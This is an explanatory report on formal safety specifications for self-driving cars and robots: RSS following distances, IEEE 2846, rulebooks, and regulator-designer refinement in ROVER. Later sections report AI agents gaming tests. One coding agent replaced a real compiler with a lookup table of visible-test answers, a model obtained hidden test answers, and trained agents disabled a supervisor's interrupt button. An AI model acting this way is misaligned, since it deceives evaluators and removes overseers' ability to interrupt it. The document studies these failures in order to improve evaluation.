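Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The minimum braking required of the rear car is b, and the maximum braking assumed for the front car is B. A car that brakes steadily at b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops, but the rear car may have reached v + aρ by the time it brakes. If d is negative, the safe distance is zero.

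The equation compares only where the cars stop, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Under that assumption, once the two speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both cars stop, so it can't be smallest partway through.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 kph). The rear car takes one second to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 21 metres while responding and reaches 22 m/s, and the front car stops in 25 metres.

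| Rear car's braking | Its braking distance | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 60.5 m | 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m |
| 6 m/s² | 40.3 m | 21 + 40.3 − 25 = 36.3 m |

A regulator and a carmaker could accept the equation and still disagree about whether a car 45 metres behind another is safe, as they could about the reaction time in the German motorway rule.

There is little reason to dispute the mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car never hits the one in front if it responds as the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rule requires whenever the gap falls below the safe distance. The gap must become unsafe before any collision, and at that moment the car still has just enough room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) goes further and uses a theorem prover to show that the RSS rule for cars driving in line prevents collisions.

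The proof holds only if the car in front brakes no harder than assumed. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a car following at 36.3 metres is five metres too close and, in the worst case, hits it at about 28 kph. A regulator could prevent this by assuming harder braking, but that would lengthen every gap on the road. If every car ahead might stop dead, the safe distance becomes 61.3 metres even with the better brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally on that assumption. They argue that regulation should set these values, perhaps with different ones for human drivers, wet roads and ice.

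The equation also involves a choice. Maierhofer and colleagues' safe distance for German motorways doesn't allow for acceleration during the response time. With braking of 4 m/s² and the other values above, it gives 45 metres instead of 56.5. Both equations are exact, but a regulator still has to decide whether a following car might be speeding up at the worst moment. RSS also tries to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that this line depends on what a society accepts.

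### What IEEE 2846 leaves to regulators

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, has tried to get the industry to agree on such assumptions through its standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022. According to Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, about 30 organisations took part with one vote each, including Ford, Uber, Waymo and Nvidia. They used RSS as one source but did not make it compulsory.

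For a set of common situations, the standard lists the minimum that designers have to take into account about other road users. A car following another has to have a limit for how hard the vehicle in front may brake. A car passing a pedestrian has to have limits for how fast the pedestrian may move sideways and how quickly they may speed up. In its slides on the standard, IEEE (2022) writes the braking limit as

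β ≤ β_max

and gives no value for β_max. The value has to be "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This still leaves a lot of room. An emergency stop at 10 m/s² may be rare, but if someone can measure how often it happens, the definition alone doesn't exclude it.

The slides also state that the standard's checking methods set no pass/fail criteria for a given situation. Jack Weast of Intel, who chaired the working group, told Fierce Sensors that governments could use the standard as a minimum when writing their own rules. In January 2022, IEEE knew of only two such values in regulation. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping treated braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German regulation let designers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The German figure would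 raise the two safe distances above to 61.5 and 41.3 metres.

Published measurements don't settle the values either. IEEE reviewed 30 documents on how road users move. The top pedestrian speeds in those documents included 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory, 4.6 m/s for people crossing a road illegally, and 12.4 m/s for people running across one. The last figure is about the top speed of a world-class sprinter. A car that had to allow for it would need to slow down for almost anyone standing near the kerb.

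Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users’ Behavior From Realistic Data*, used the standard's method to look for limits in real traffic. Their nearly three hours of drone video from a German university campus showed 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program found every instance of four situations and took the highest value of each measurement as the limit. In 73 cases of a car driving beside a cyclist, the cyclist's highest sideways speed was zero. A designer who used that limit would assume that cyclists never drift towards a passing car. More video would probably raise the figure, but someone would still have to decide how many hours are enough and whether one reckless cyclist should set the limit for everyone.

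A later guide, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to choose and validate values. According to IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the guide covers different kinds of performance target, so people must choose a target before judging whether a value is good enough. The same page states that IEEE 2846 leaves out errors in perception, such as a misjudged gap, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

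### Ranking rules that conflict

Even when every number is agreed, a car may be unable to obey all its rules, as with the parked vehicle beside Singapore's double white line. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a company that developed self-driving cars, handle such conflicts by ranking the rules.

In a rulebook, each rule gives a trip a score of zero if the trip obeys it and a higher score for a worse violation. A speed rule might count the seconds a car spends above 45 kph. When the rules form a single ranked list, a program compares two possible trips on the top rule first. If one trip violates that rule less, the program ranks that trip higher, regardless of the lower rules. If the trips tie, the program moves down to the next rule.

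Censi and colleagues tested how a car would overtake a stationary vehicle when clearance ranked above lane keeping, and when the ranking was reversed. With clearance first, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. With lane keeping first, the car stayed in its lane and passed too close. The formulas for both rules were the same in each case, so agreeing on what the rules meant would not have determined which path to take.

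The ranking of rules can also determine which vehicle a car hits. In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one in its lane and one in the next. The car could brake at only 3.5 m/s² and needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the other lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and a slower impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle that was driving the wrong way, which made the impact faster but kept the car from being at fault. Censi and colleagues say that this ranking captures the idea behind RSS, which critics have faulted for its focus on blame.

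They think national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, and that manufacturers should settle the details. A rulebook can leave two rules unranked so that manufacturers can choose between them. For example, a regulator could put safety at the top and let each manufacturer decide between comfort and speed. But if the regulator left clearance and lane keeping unranked by mistake, two approved cars could behave differently beside the same parked vehicle.

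The number of choices grows quickly as rules are added. NuTonomy's software used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs to put in order. Censi and colleagues suggest sorting the rules into a dozen ranked groups, which leaves only 66 pairs of groups to order.

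### Ranking and weighting

A designer can also give each violation a numerical weight, instead of ranking the rules, and have the car choose the trip with the lowest total. The weights are easy to adjust, but many minor penalties can together outweigh a serious one. Suppose passing a cyclist dangerously close adds 100 points, while waiting behind the cyclist adds 40 for hard braking, 30 for the delay and 35 for missing a pick-up time. Waiting totals 105, so the car makes the dangerous pass. Raising the penalty for the pass to 1,000 would prevent it here, but enough inconveniences could still total more than 1,000.

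If the rule on cyclists ranked highest, no amount of delay could justify the pass. But a tiny violation of a high rule would also outweigh an enormous violation of a lower one. A car might, for example, brush past another vehicle to avoid putting a wheel slightly over the centre line. As a compromise, Censi and colleagues let a designer add up weighted violations for rules of equal rank. In one of their tests, changing a single weight altered where a car changed lanes before a junction. Regulators who approved only the ranking would have no control over that weight.

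### The Reasonable Crowd study

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested how well a ranking matches people's judgement. They created 92 simulated traffic scenarios, with several ways of driving through each. Sixty-five people with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and said which showed more reasonable driving. They gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, and Helou and colleagues combined the answers into a single preference for each pair.

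Experts had already written and ranked 14 rules without seeing the answers. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users came first, then avoiding collisions with vehicles, with speed limits and lane keeping near the bottom. The ranking left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because the experts had not ranked clearance on the left against clearance on the right. For the other pairs, the ranking matched the crowd's preference 78.9 per cent of the time. The median participant matched the crowd's preference 84.1 per cent of the time.

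So the ranking did almost as well as a typical person, but it missed some easy cases. Helou and colleagues used a small decision tree, a series of yes/no questions learned from the data, to fill in the undecided pairs, and then sorted the results by how much people agreed.

| Share of people on the majority side | Pairs | Ranking with decision tree matched the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or less | 180 | 57.4% |
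| More than 90% | 763 | 86.8% |

No ranking could have pleased everyone when people were almost evenly split. But the ranking was still wrong about 13 per cent of the time when more than nine in ten agreed. These errors make up roughly a quarter of its mistakes, and differences of opinion don't explain them.

In one pair of videos, the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right in one and strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the other. All 14 people preferred the second, but the ranking forbade it because driving on the correct side ranked higher than keeping enough distance. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a high-ranked rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data. That would fix this case, but the regulator and the designer would also have to agree on the threshold.

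Other mistakes came from the rules themselves. The rule on pedestrians beside the road required so much space that a car had to change lanes, and all 14 people thought the lane change was worse than driving on. The rule on pedestrians in the road made too little allowance for speed, and 33 of 34 people preferred a slower car that scored worse under the rule. No rule required a car to give way at a pedestrian crossing. Experts had agreed on all these rules before the crowd exposed the problems.

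A model that added up violations, using weights learned from the crowd's answers, matched 79.1 per cent of preferences, about the same as the 78.4 per cent for the ranking with its decision tree. But in a case where the car hit either a pedestrian or a vehicle, it would hit the pedestrian under the weighted model and the vehicle under the ranking. Of the 34 people asked, 29 chose the vehicle. A regulator that looked only at the overall scores could therefore judge the two methods equally safe.

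*ScenicRules* (2026) tried a newer rulebook on the same videos and found that it still differed from the crowd in about 20 per cent of pairs. It attributes much of the gap to differences between people, though Helou and colleagues' near-unanimous pairs suggest that this is only part of the reason. Rankings adjusted to each scenario fitted better, but a regulator can't write a separate ranking for every street. A ranking that has only one scenario to fit can be expected to do somewhat better, but people's priorities did seem to depend on the situation. For example, when pedestrians came too close to the car, most people wanted it to keep its course instead of swerving.

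The study is a limited guide to safety. The simulations had sunny weather, no bicycles and no traffic lights, and the videos did not always show whether a collision had happened. Helou and colleagues chose scenarios with difficult trade-offs, so the scores don't apply to ordinary driving. They also asked ordinary drivers what was reasonable, which may differ from what a regulator or an engineer would consider safe.

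### Disagreements over meaning, facts and acceptable risk

A regulator that wants a following distance of 56.5 metres and a carmaker that wants 36.3 metres might disagree about what the rule means, how cars behave, or how much risk is acceptable. A formula helps with some of these disagreements more than others.

A formal rule can remove disagreements over meaning. "Don't hit a car from behind" is unclear when the car in front rolls backwards down a hill into the one behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noticed this problem while writing their definitions and added separate ones for cars moving towards each other. They also specify that the distance between cars runs from the front of one to the back of the other. People who read these definitions correctly have no reason to disagree on either point.

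The regulator and the carmaker can still disagree over facts, but the formula makes it clear where they disagree. If the regulator believes that the car brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road and the carmaker says 6, they can test it on a track. They can also use the formula to calculate that the difference changes the resulting distance by about 20 metres at this speed.

A disagreement over acceptable risk is easier to miss. Suppose both sides study the same recordings of emergency stops and find that 5 per cent of cars brake harder than 8 m/s² and 0.1 per cent brake harder than 10. The carmaker proposes a limit of 8 and the regulator wants 10, which would add five metres to the required gap between cars. They agree on the facts, so more recordings won't settle the disagreement. They have to decide how often a car may follow too closely to stop in time. But in the finished formula, the limit of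 8 looks like a property of cars, so an engineer could choose it and a regulator could approve it without either realising that it was a policy decision about how much risk to accept.

Mobileye, which developed RSS, says the regulator should decide how often failures are acceptable. Inspired by air bags and aviation, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed that society would tolerate about one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. In a later announcement, Mobileye asked for an average time between failures at least as good as that of humans, and for companies to be open about where reasonable risk ends. Failures and deaths are different measures, but nobody can derive either target from RSS's equation for following distance.

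The carmaker and the regulator can agree on a safe distance while disagreeing about the assumptions behind it. Suppose the carmaker assumes a response time of one second and braking of 6 m/s², while the regulator assumes half a second and 4.3 m/s². At 20 m/s, their safe distances are 36.3 and 36.5 metres, so they could easily settle on 36.5 metres and think they agreed. At 30 m/s, the same assumptions give 60.1 and 70.7 metres. They would discover the problem sooner if the rule contained the equation and its inputs, not just the result. They would also need to note whether each input was measured or chosen and, for a limit on other drivers' behaviour, how often they expect drivers to exceed it.

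## Whether refinement against a shared specification makes systems safer

A carmaker can accept every number in a rule and still build a car that breaks it. To make the car safer, the designer has to use the regulator's test results to change how the car drives. Sakano and colleagues at the University of Maryland appear to be the only researchers who have tested this whole process, from the first rule to the retrained system. They published their method as SAFE-SMART in November 2025 and revised it as ROVER in 2026.

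### One round of testing and retraining

The racing car drove a single circuit in the Nintendo game Mario Kart, with no moving obstacles. Its original reward was based on passing checkpoints, not standing still, staying on drivable ground and finishing laps quickly. The controller chooses its actions partly at random, so it drives differently each time from the same start. Sakano and colleagues recorded 100 runs and scored them against three STL rules. The regulator saw that the car was driving less safely to finish laps faster and recommended putting safety first. The designer then raised the penalties for speeding and for leaving the road, gave lap time less weight, and retrained the car.

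The robot, an inexpensive wheeled TurtleBot3, learned to reach random targets without hitting obstacles in a simulated arena five metres square. It moved forward at a constant speed and chose from five turning speeds. Its rules were to keep sharp turns short, reach the target within 800 steps, and move away from an obstacle within 50 steps of coming closer than half a metre. After the first scores, the designer added a small penalty for changing turning speed and a larger one for being near obstacles, then trained the robot for a few hundred more attempts.

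### How ROVER scores a batch of traces

Every trace has a robustness value for each rule. ROVER condenses the values for one rule into three scores:

- The total robustness value is the sum over all traces.
- The largest robustness value is, despite its name, the smallest value in the batch, which belongs to the worst trace.
- The average violation robustness value is the mean of the negative values only.

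Suppose five runs have robustness values of 12, 5, 1, −2 and −10 on the speed rule. The total is 6 and the average violation is −6. If the designer fixes the milder violation, so that −2 becomes 1, the total rises to 9 and the satisfaction rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent. But the average violation falls from −6 to −10, because it now includes only the severe failure. A regulator who looked at that score alone would think the car had become worse.

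The total can also mislead in the other direction. If the designer leaves both violations uncorrected and slows the slowest run further, raising its value from 12 to 32, the total rises by 20, but the car breaks the rule as often as before.

Sakano and colleagues give examples of how a regulator could turn the scores into advice. If all three scores are strongly negative, the designer should improve the system on that rule. If the worst value is far below the average violation, the designer should investigate rare but severe failures. If all three are near zero, the designer doesn't need to do anything. A system that always passes by a wide margin fits none of these descriptions. Its total is large and positive, and its average violation is undefined because it has no violations.

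### The results

| Rule | Passed before | Passed after | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: stay below the speed limit | 30% | 83% | Improved |
| Car: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | Unchanged |
| Car: no acceleration until a sharp turn ends | 87% | 95% | Improved |
| Robot: keep sharp turns short | 9% | 36% | Unchanged |
| Robot: reach the target within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | Improved |
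| Robot: do not linger near obstacles | 45% | 67% | Unchanged |

After retraining, the robot satisfied each of the six rules more often. Only the smallest increase, from 87 to 95 per cent, is close to what chance could produce with about 100 runs before retraining and 100 after. The robot was still far from reliable. It reached its target in 87 of 100 simulated runs but met the time limit in only 54, and it broke the rule on sharp turns in nearly two-thirds of the runs.

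The worst violation became less severe on only three rules, and a single severe failure can do more harm than many slight ones. The robot lingered near obstacles less often after retraining, but its worst approach was as bad as before. On the track rule, a pass always scored 1 and a failure always scored −19, whether the car returned one step late or never returned, so the worst score could not have improved unless every run had passed. The regulator could learn no more from robustness on this rule than from a pass-or-fail verdict.

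### The trial on a physical robot

Sakano and colleagues then ran the old and new controllers on a real TurtleBot3. They used an enclosure 2.5 metres square, a quarter of the simulated area, and halved the robot's speed. The robot started in one corner with a target a metre ahead and a metre to the left. It often failed to reach the target with the old controller but reached it with the new one, although it turned more often than in simulation. The improvement therefore carried over to the real robot, but the trial used only one starting point and one target.

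ROVER's abstract claims a 27 per cent improvement in smooth navigation on the physical robot. The rate in simulation rose by 27 points, from 9 to 36 per cent, and the account of the physical trial describes the robot's paths but doesn't report how many runs obeyed the rule, so the abstract's figure seems to come from the simulation. Since the real robot turned more often, its improvement on this rule may well have been smaller.

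### Errors in the published figures

Sakano and colleagues report an average increase in satisfaction of 43.8 per cent, but the changes in the table (53, 91, 8, 27, 36 and 22 points) average 39.5. The likely cause is a caption that lists the increase for the rule on sharp turns as 53, when the rise from 9 to 36 is 27. Using 53 instead of 27 gives an average of 43.8. The text also lists the robot's starting rate on the obstacle rule as 18 per cent, whereas the table lists 45.

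The speed limit is more puzzling because SAFE-SMART sets it at 900 metres per minute (54 kph) and ROVER sets it at 90 kph, yet both report the same satisfaction rates, 30 and 83 per cent. If the same runs had faced a much higher limit, more should have passed. Speeds in a video game have no natural unit, so Sakano and colleagues may have relabelled one threshold without changing it, but a designer with only the two documents could not tell whether they did.

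As first published, the obstacle rule also required the robot to retreat to a distance of "X" metres, with no value for X. None of these errors reverses a result, but they show how easily a formal rule and its documentation can become inconsistent, even within one research team.

### Whether the feedback caused the improvement

The experiment compares each system with its own earlier version. No second system received the same amount of extra training without the regulator's feedback, so we can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra training. This is a particular problem for the robot, which Sakano and colleagues describe as poorly trained at the start, after only 500 attempts. Its rate of reaching the target in time tripled, although neither change to the reward concerned time. Smoother paths may have been quicker, but a few hundred more attempts under the old reward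 might also have produced the improvement.

Each system had only one revision, so the experiment can't show whether further rounds would keep helping. It also can't show how much the results depended on luck in training, since reinforcement learning can produce quite different controllers from the same reward. Testing one controller 100 times doesn't measure that variation.

Sakano and colleagues do not report using human participants as regulator and designer. If the same people wrote the rules, interpreted the scores and changed the reward, they had little chance of misunderstanding one another, while a company and a government agency would have more.

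*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) makes the comparison that ROVER lacks, though on simpler tasks. Simulated agents learned to move around small grids under one of three rewards. The first was given only for the task, the second was given at the end of a run that satisfied a temporal-logic formula, and the third was also given for progress towards satisfying it. The table shows how many training runs produced an agent that always satisfied the formula.

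| Task | Task reward only | Reward for satisfying the formula | Reward for progress as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit coloured squares among bombs | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Visit coloured squares near a moving enemy | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Behave when the supervisor is absent | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Reach gold without drinking whisky | 27 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

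In the tasks with coloured squares, agents that learned from the task reward alone failed even with a million attempts, while agents that also received credit for progress succeeded within 3,000. More training therefore did not make up for the missing specification. In the whisky task, agents with only the task reward caught up when they trained for longer. The TurtleBot's improvement may have required the specification, or longer training on the task reward alone may have been enough.

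The racing car's improvement on the speed rule is easier to attribute to the feedback, because its original reward favoured fast laps and more practice under that reward would probably not have taught it to slow down. Similarly, in another of Bacchiani's tasks, an agent could earn more by disabling a button that lets a supervisor interrupt it. Agents with only the task reward disabled the button in 47 of 50 training runs, and agents that learned from the formula never did.

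A convincing test of ROVER would train many cars from the same starting point. Two equal groups would train for the same length of time, one on a reward revised in response to the regulator's scores and the other on the original reward. Comparing them would show what the feedback added. A third group, whose designer received the same advice in plain English, would show whether the formulas made a difference. Sakano and colleagues' results are equally consistent with the designer only needing to be told that the car was speeding.

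### Passing a rule that never applied

A car that never leaves the track satisfies the rule "if you leave the track, return within 60 steps". That is good driving, but it gives the regulator no evidence about what the car would do if another vehicle pushed it onto the grass. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It counts towards the satisfaction rate just as much as leaving the track and returning in time.

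Bacchiani's main example is a grid that an agent has to cross without falling into a hole. If the agent steps on a certain square, it must later visit another to reset something. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses the first square and then visits the reset square, while the other avoids both. Both routes earn the same reward and satisfy the same formula, but only the route through the reset square shows that the agent can carry out the reset.

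Bacchiani tells the two apart by assuming that the reset is impossible and checking the trace again. The route that avoids both squares still passes, so its success didn't depend on the reset requirement. The other route now fails. A regulator could do the same with the track rule by treating every return to the track as impossible, so that only cars that never left it would still pass.

Bacchiani calculates a vacuity score, the share of successful runs in which the requirement never applied. In a simulated taxi task, every trained agent avoided the situation that would have obliged it to return for maintenance, so the score was 100 per cent. The agents all satisfied the formula without showing that they would return for maintenance when required.

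The reward can affect this too. On the grid with the reset square, agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula avoided the reset more often than comparable agents, while those also rewarded for progress avoided it less often. A regulator could publish the vacuity score beside the satisfaction rate and start some of the racing car's tests on the grass. The 99 per cent rate on the track rule would mean more if it included runs in which the car had to return to the track.

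### Loopholes that survive retraining

Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a specification while defeating its purpose. For example, the car that spends 60 steps on the grass for every step on the track would have a satisfaction rate of 100 per cent, even though it is on the track less than 2 per cent of the time.

Nothing suggests that the retrained car drove like this. The designer penalised it for leaving the track, so each extra step on the grass presumably reduced its reward. But if the designer had rewarded it only for satisfying the formula, a car that used the loophole would have received the same reward as one that stayed on the track, and both would have had the same satisfaction rate. A regulator could detect the difference by also measuring the share of time each car spends on the track.

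The robot's rule on sharp turns is harder to exploit, but it has a loophole too. Read step by step, the formula requires six gentle steps in a row, starting no more than 50 steps after any sharp one. A robot could repeatedly turn sharply for 50 steps and gently for six, and it would still comply while turning sharply for 89 per cent of the run. Requiring a longer gentle period would narrow the loophole but not close it. Since the rule exists to reduce wheel wear, the regulator would do better to limit total sharp turning.

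Repeated refinement doesn't remove a loophole in the specification, because each round tests the system against the same formula. It may even make matters worse, since a designer who tries many rewards and keeps whichever scores best will eventually produce a car that exploits the loophole, if that is easier than driving well. The regulator therefore has to revise the formula as the designer revises the system, and someone has to watch the runs that pass to find the loopholes.

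### Specification overfitting

A system can score better against its specification without exploiting any loophole and still become worse in other ways. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "specification overfitting" for systems that focus so heavily on specified measurements that they do worse at the task or at meeting the broader requirement behind the measurements.

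The designer of the driverless shuttle could satisfy the pedestrian rule 100 per cent of the time by making the shuttle stop whenever anyone comes into view. The shuttle would rarely finish a lap, and drivers stuck behind it might overtake on a bend. The formula covers only the distance between the shuttle and pedestrians, so a report on that rule would show only the improvement. The regulator would also need to know how long journeys took and what happened to other traffic.

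Researchers have given designers little guidance on this. Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measured some additional requirement, such as fairness or robustness to unusual inputs. In 62, researchers tried to improve the measurement, and 48 examined how this affected other measurements. But 59 offered no advice on how to use the results during development, and only one gave a concrete recommendation. Most of the papers concerned language or image processing, not temporal logic, but the difficulty is similar.

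The law can add to the pressure. Under the European Union's AI Act, a system that complies with an official technical standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Roth and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly assumes that every requirement has a measurement that captures it accurately, and that changing a system to pass will not harm its overall performance. If either assumption is false, a designer can gain legal protection while making a worse product. A regulator that relied on ROVER's scores would make the same assumptions unless it also measured how well the system did its job.

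### Publishing the rules and withholding some tests

Bacchiani's results support Sakano and colleagues' advice to let designers train with the regulator's rules. In three of the four tasks in the table, the only method that worked was giving the agent credit for progress towards satisfying a formula. A designer who received only a pass rate, and not the formula itself, could not build such a reward. If the rules were secret, the designer also could not point out mistakes in them, such as a speed limit in the wrong unit.

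But designers who know how the regulator will test them may prepare only for the test. The usual answer is to publish the rules and keep some test cases secret. For the racing car, the regulator could publish the formulas, the thresholds and the checking program, but choose new tracks and starting positions for the final test.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried a similar arrangement with AI agents that write software. Each agent received a full written specification for a program, such as a database or a compiler, and a set of visible tests that it could run repeatedly while revising its program. The researchers then ran withheld tests, which added no requirements but combined features that the visible tests had mostly checked one at a time.

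Across 30 tasks, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the withheld ones. One agent, Claude Code, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the withheld tests, depending on how it searched for improvements. Most failures came from programs whose parts did not work together. In one database, each type of query worked on its own, and the database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the withheld ones.

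In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. Instead, it stored the correct outputs for the visible tests in a table and looked them up. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the withheld ones. The search program replaced it with the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. A regulator who judged each round by the same known tests could make the same choice.

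More rounds did not reliably reduce the gap between visible and withheld scores. In an earlier experiment on speeding up graphics-processor code, the gap between success on the visible measure and in realistic use grew from 26.4 points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to nine on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

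Zhao and colleagues overstate the case by calling the whole gap between visible and withheld test scores "reward hacking". The withheld tests were more complicated, so an agent could fail them because it was unable to do the work, and the researchers found that deliberate exploits were rare. The distinction matters less to a regulator, since a high score on the visible tests was a poor guide to the quality of the finished program either way.

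### How withheld tests can fail

Withheld tests help only if they stay hidden. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model had obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

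The controller in Mario Kart had no obvious way to read the checking program. A system that can run software or search files might be able to read it, so the regulator would have to keep the tests on a separate machine and inspect successful runs for signs of cheating.

Some shortcuts also pass tests that the system has never seen. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three cases in which a coding agent used a rule of thumb that passed both the visible and the withheld tests without solving the problem in general. The withheld tests missed the same errors as the visible ones. A car that exploits the 60-step rule would likewise pass on any number of secret tracks, because the regulator would judge every run by the same faulty formula.

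Repeated use reveals hidden tests to the designer. Suppose a designer submits 20 versions of a car, each of which would obey a rule 90 per cent of the time in the long run. If the regulator tests each version on 100 independent runs, the best will score about 95 or 96 per cent by luck. A designer who keeps that version will mistakenly think it is better than the others. If the regulator also explains which runs failed, the designer can fix those cases without fixing similar ones. The regulator can avoid both problems by using one set of hidden cases for feedback between rounds and a fresh set for the final decision.

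Withheld cases should test only what the regulator has published, or the designer will have to guess at secret requirements. For the track rule, the regulator should publish both the formula and its purpose, which is that the car should spend the race on the track and return promptly if it leaves. The regulator could then measure time on the track in the final test without surprising anyone. If the car satisfied the formula but not its purpose, both sides would know that the formula needed changing.

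### What a batch of traces can miss

The retrained car broke the track rule once in 100 runs, so its true failure rate could still be nearly 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That estimate applies only to the circuit on which the car was tested, with the same start and no obstacles. Another 10,000 runs there would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show how the car drives on a different circuit.

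Rules about rare events are harder to check. If a situation arises once in every 1,000 runs, a batch of 100 has about a 90 per cent chance of not including it. Every trace would then satisfy a rule about that situation, however badly the system would have handled it. Sakano and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit rules about events that seldom or never appear in the traces, and leave finding such events to other research.

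Even a large set of tests can omit a whole category of cases. Zhao and colleagues examined a compiler that an AI model had written under human supervision. It passed every test in a public collection of more than 900 and 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests, but only 83.3 per cent of the withheld ones. Nearly all the difference came from programs with errors, which a compiler should reject. This one accepted many of them because the public collection had tested only whether valid programs worked.

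A regulator could make the same mistake with a car by testing it only where it should keep driving and never where it should stop. To avoid this, the regulator can arrange tests that trigger each condition in the specification, such as starting a car on the grass or a robot beside an obstacle. These tests overrepresent trouble, so the regulator should report their results separately from the ordinary satisfaction rate. The tests would also need to include situations that no formula mentions, since the designer will have had no reason to train for those.

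## Whether a shared specification shortens refinement

In the racing-car and robot experiment, Sakano and colleagues measured how often each system obeyed its rules. They didn't measure how long the work took or say how many days a round lasted, but they list "a lengthy iterative process between the regulator and designer" among their method's limitations. They also mention the high cost of redesigning a system when errors are found late in verification. Agreeing on a specification at the start might reduce that cost.

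### Drafting time and rounds

The time a system takes to win acceptance has two parts:

time to acceptance = drafting time + number of rounds × length of a round

Suppose a regulator and a designer need six rounds of five weeks each when they work from ordinary-language rules. With a shared formula they would need only four rounds of four weeks each, but they would first have to write the formula.

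| | Drafting | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-language rules | none | 6 × 5 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Shared formula, quick drafting | 10 weeks | 4 × 4 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Shared formula, slow drafting | 16 weeks | 4 × 4 weeks | 32 weeks |

The formula saves 14 weeks of rounds, so for a single system it saves time overall only if the two sides can draft it in less than 14 weeks. Drafting can take longer and still save time if they reuse the formula. If they spend 16 weeks drafting, three weeks revising the formula for a second system, and 16 weeks on each system's rounds, both systems together take 51 weeks instead of 60. Drafting also adds less calendar time if they do it while the designer is still building the system.

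With a formal specification, a program can score traces in minutes, and the two sides may spend less time arguing over what a rule means, but retraining takes as long as before. If retraining takes four of a round's five weeks, a specification can't shorten the round to less than four weeks.

The number of rounds could also rise, because an exact check may find faults that a looser review would miss, and the designer then needs more time to fix them. The system would be accepted later but would be safer, so a fair comparison of speed has to hold both groups to the same final standard.

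### Dynamic certification

The sum above treats acceptance as a single event. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that regulators approve a system for particular uses in particular settings and keep revising those approvals. A regulator might approve a delivery drone for suburbs while the designer is still preparing it for cities.

Designers and regulators start with a model that describes the system's parts, the settings it should work in, what counts as success in each, and the variations it should withstand. They can change any of these as they learn more. Testing has three stages:

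- In early-phase testing, designers check the parts and the model in a laboratory or a simulation.
- In transitional testing, they put the system into hard situations under close control, to find out where it fails.
- In confirmatory testing, the system works in its approved settings under supervision, and observers also watch for cases where it does what its designers intended but not what its users want.

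A system can go back a stage at any time. In the example that Bakirtzis and colleagues use, a drone has to land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection, and it must not land on a delivery robot on the ground. They write the mission as

(not crash) U (goal)

so the drone has to reach its goal without a crash on the way. The formula doesn't cover the flight home.

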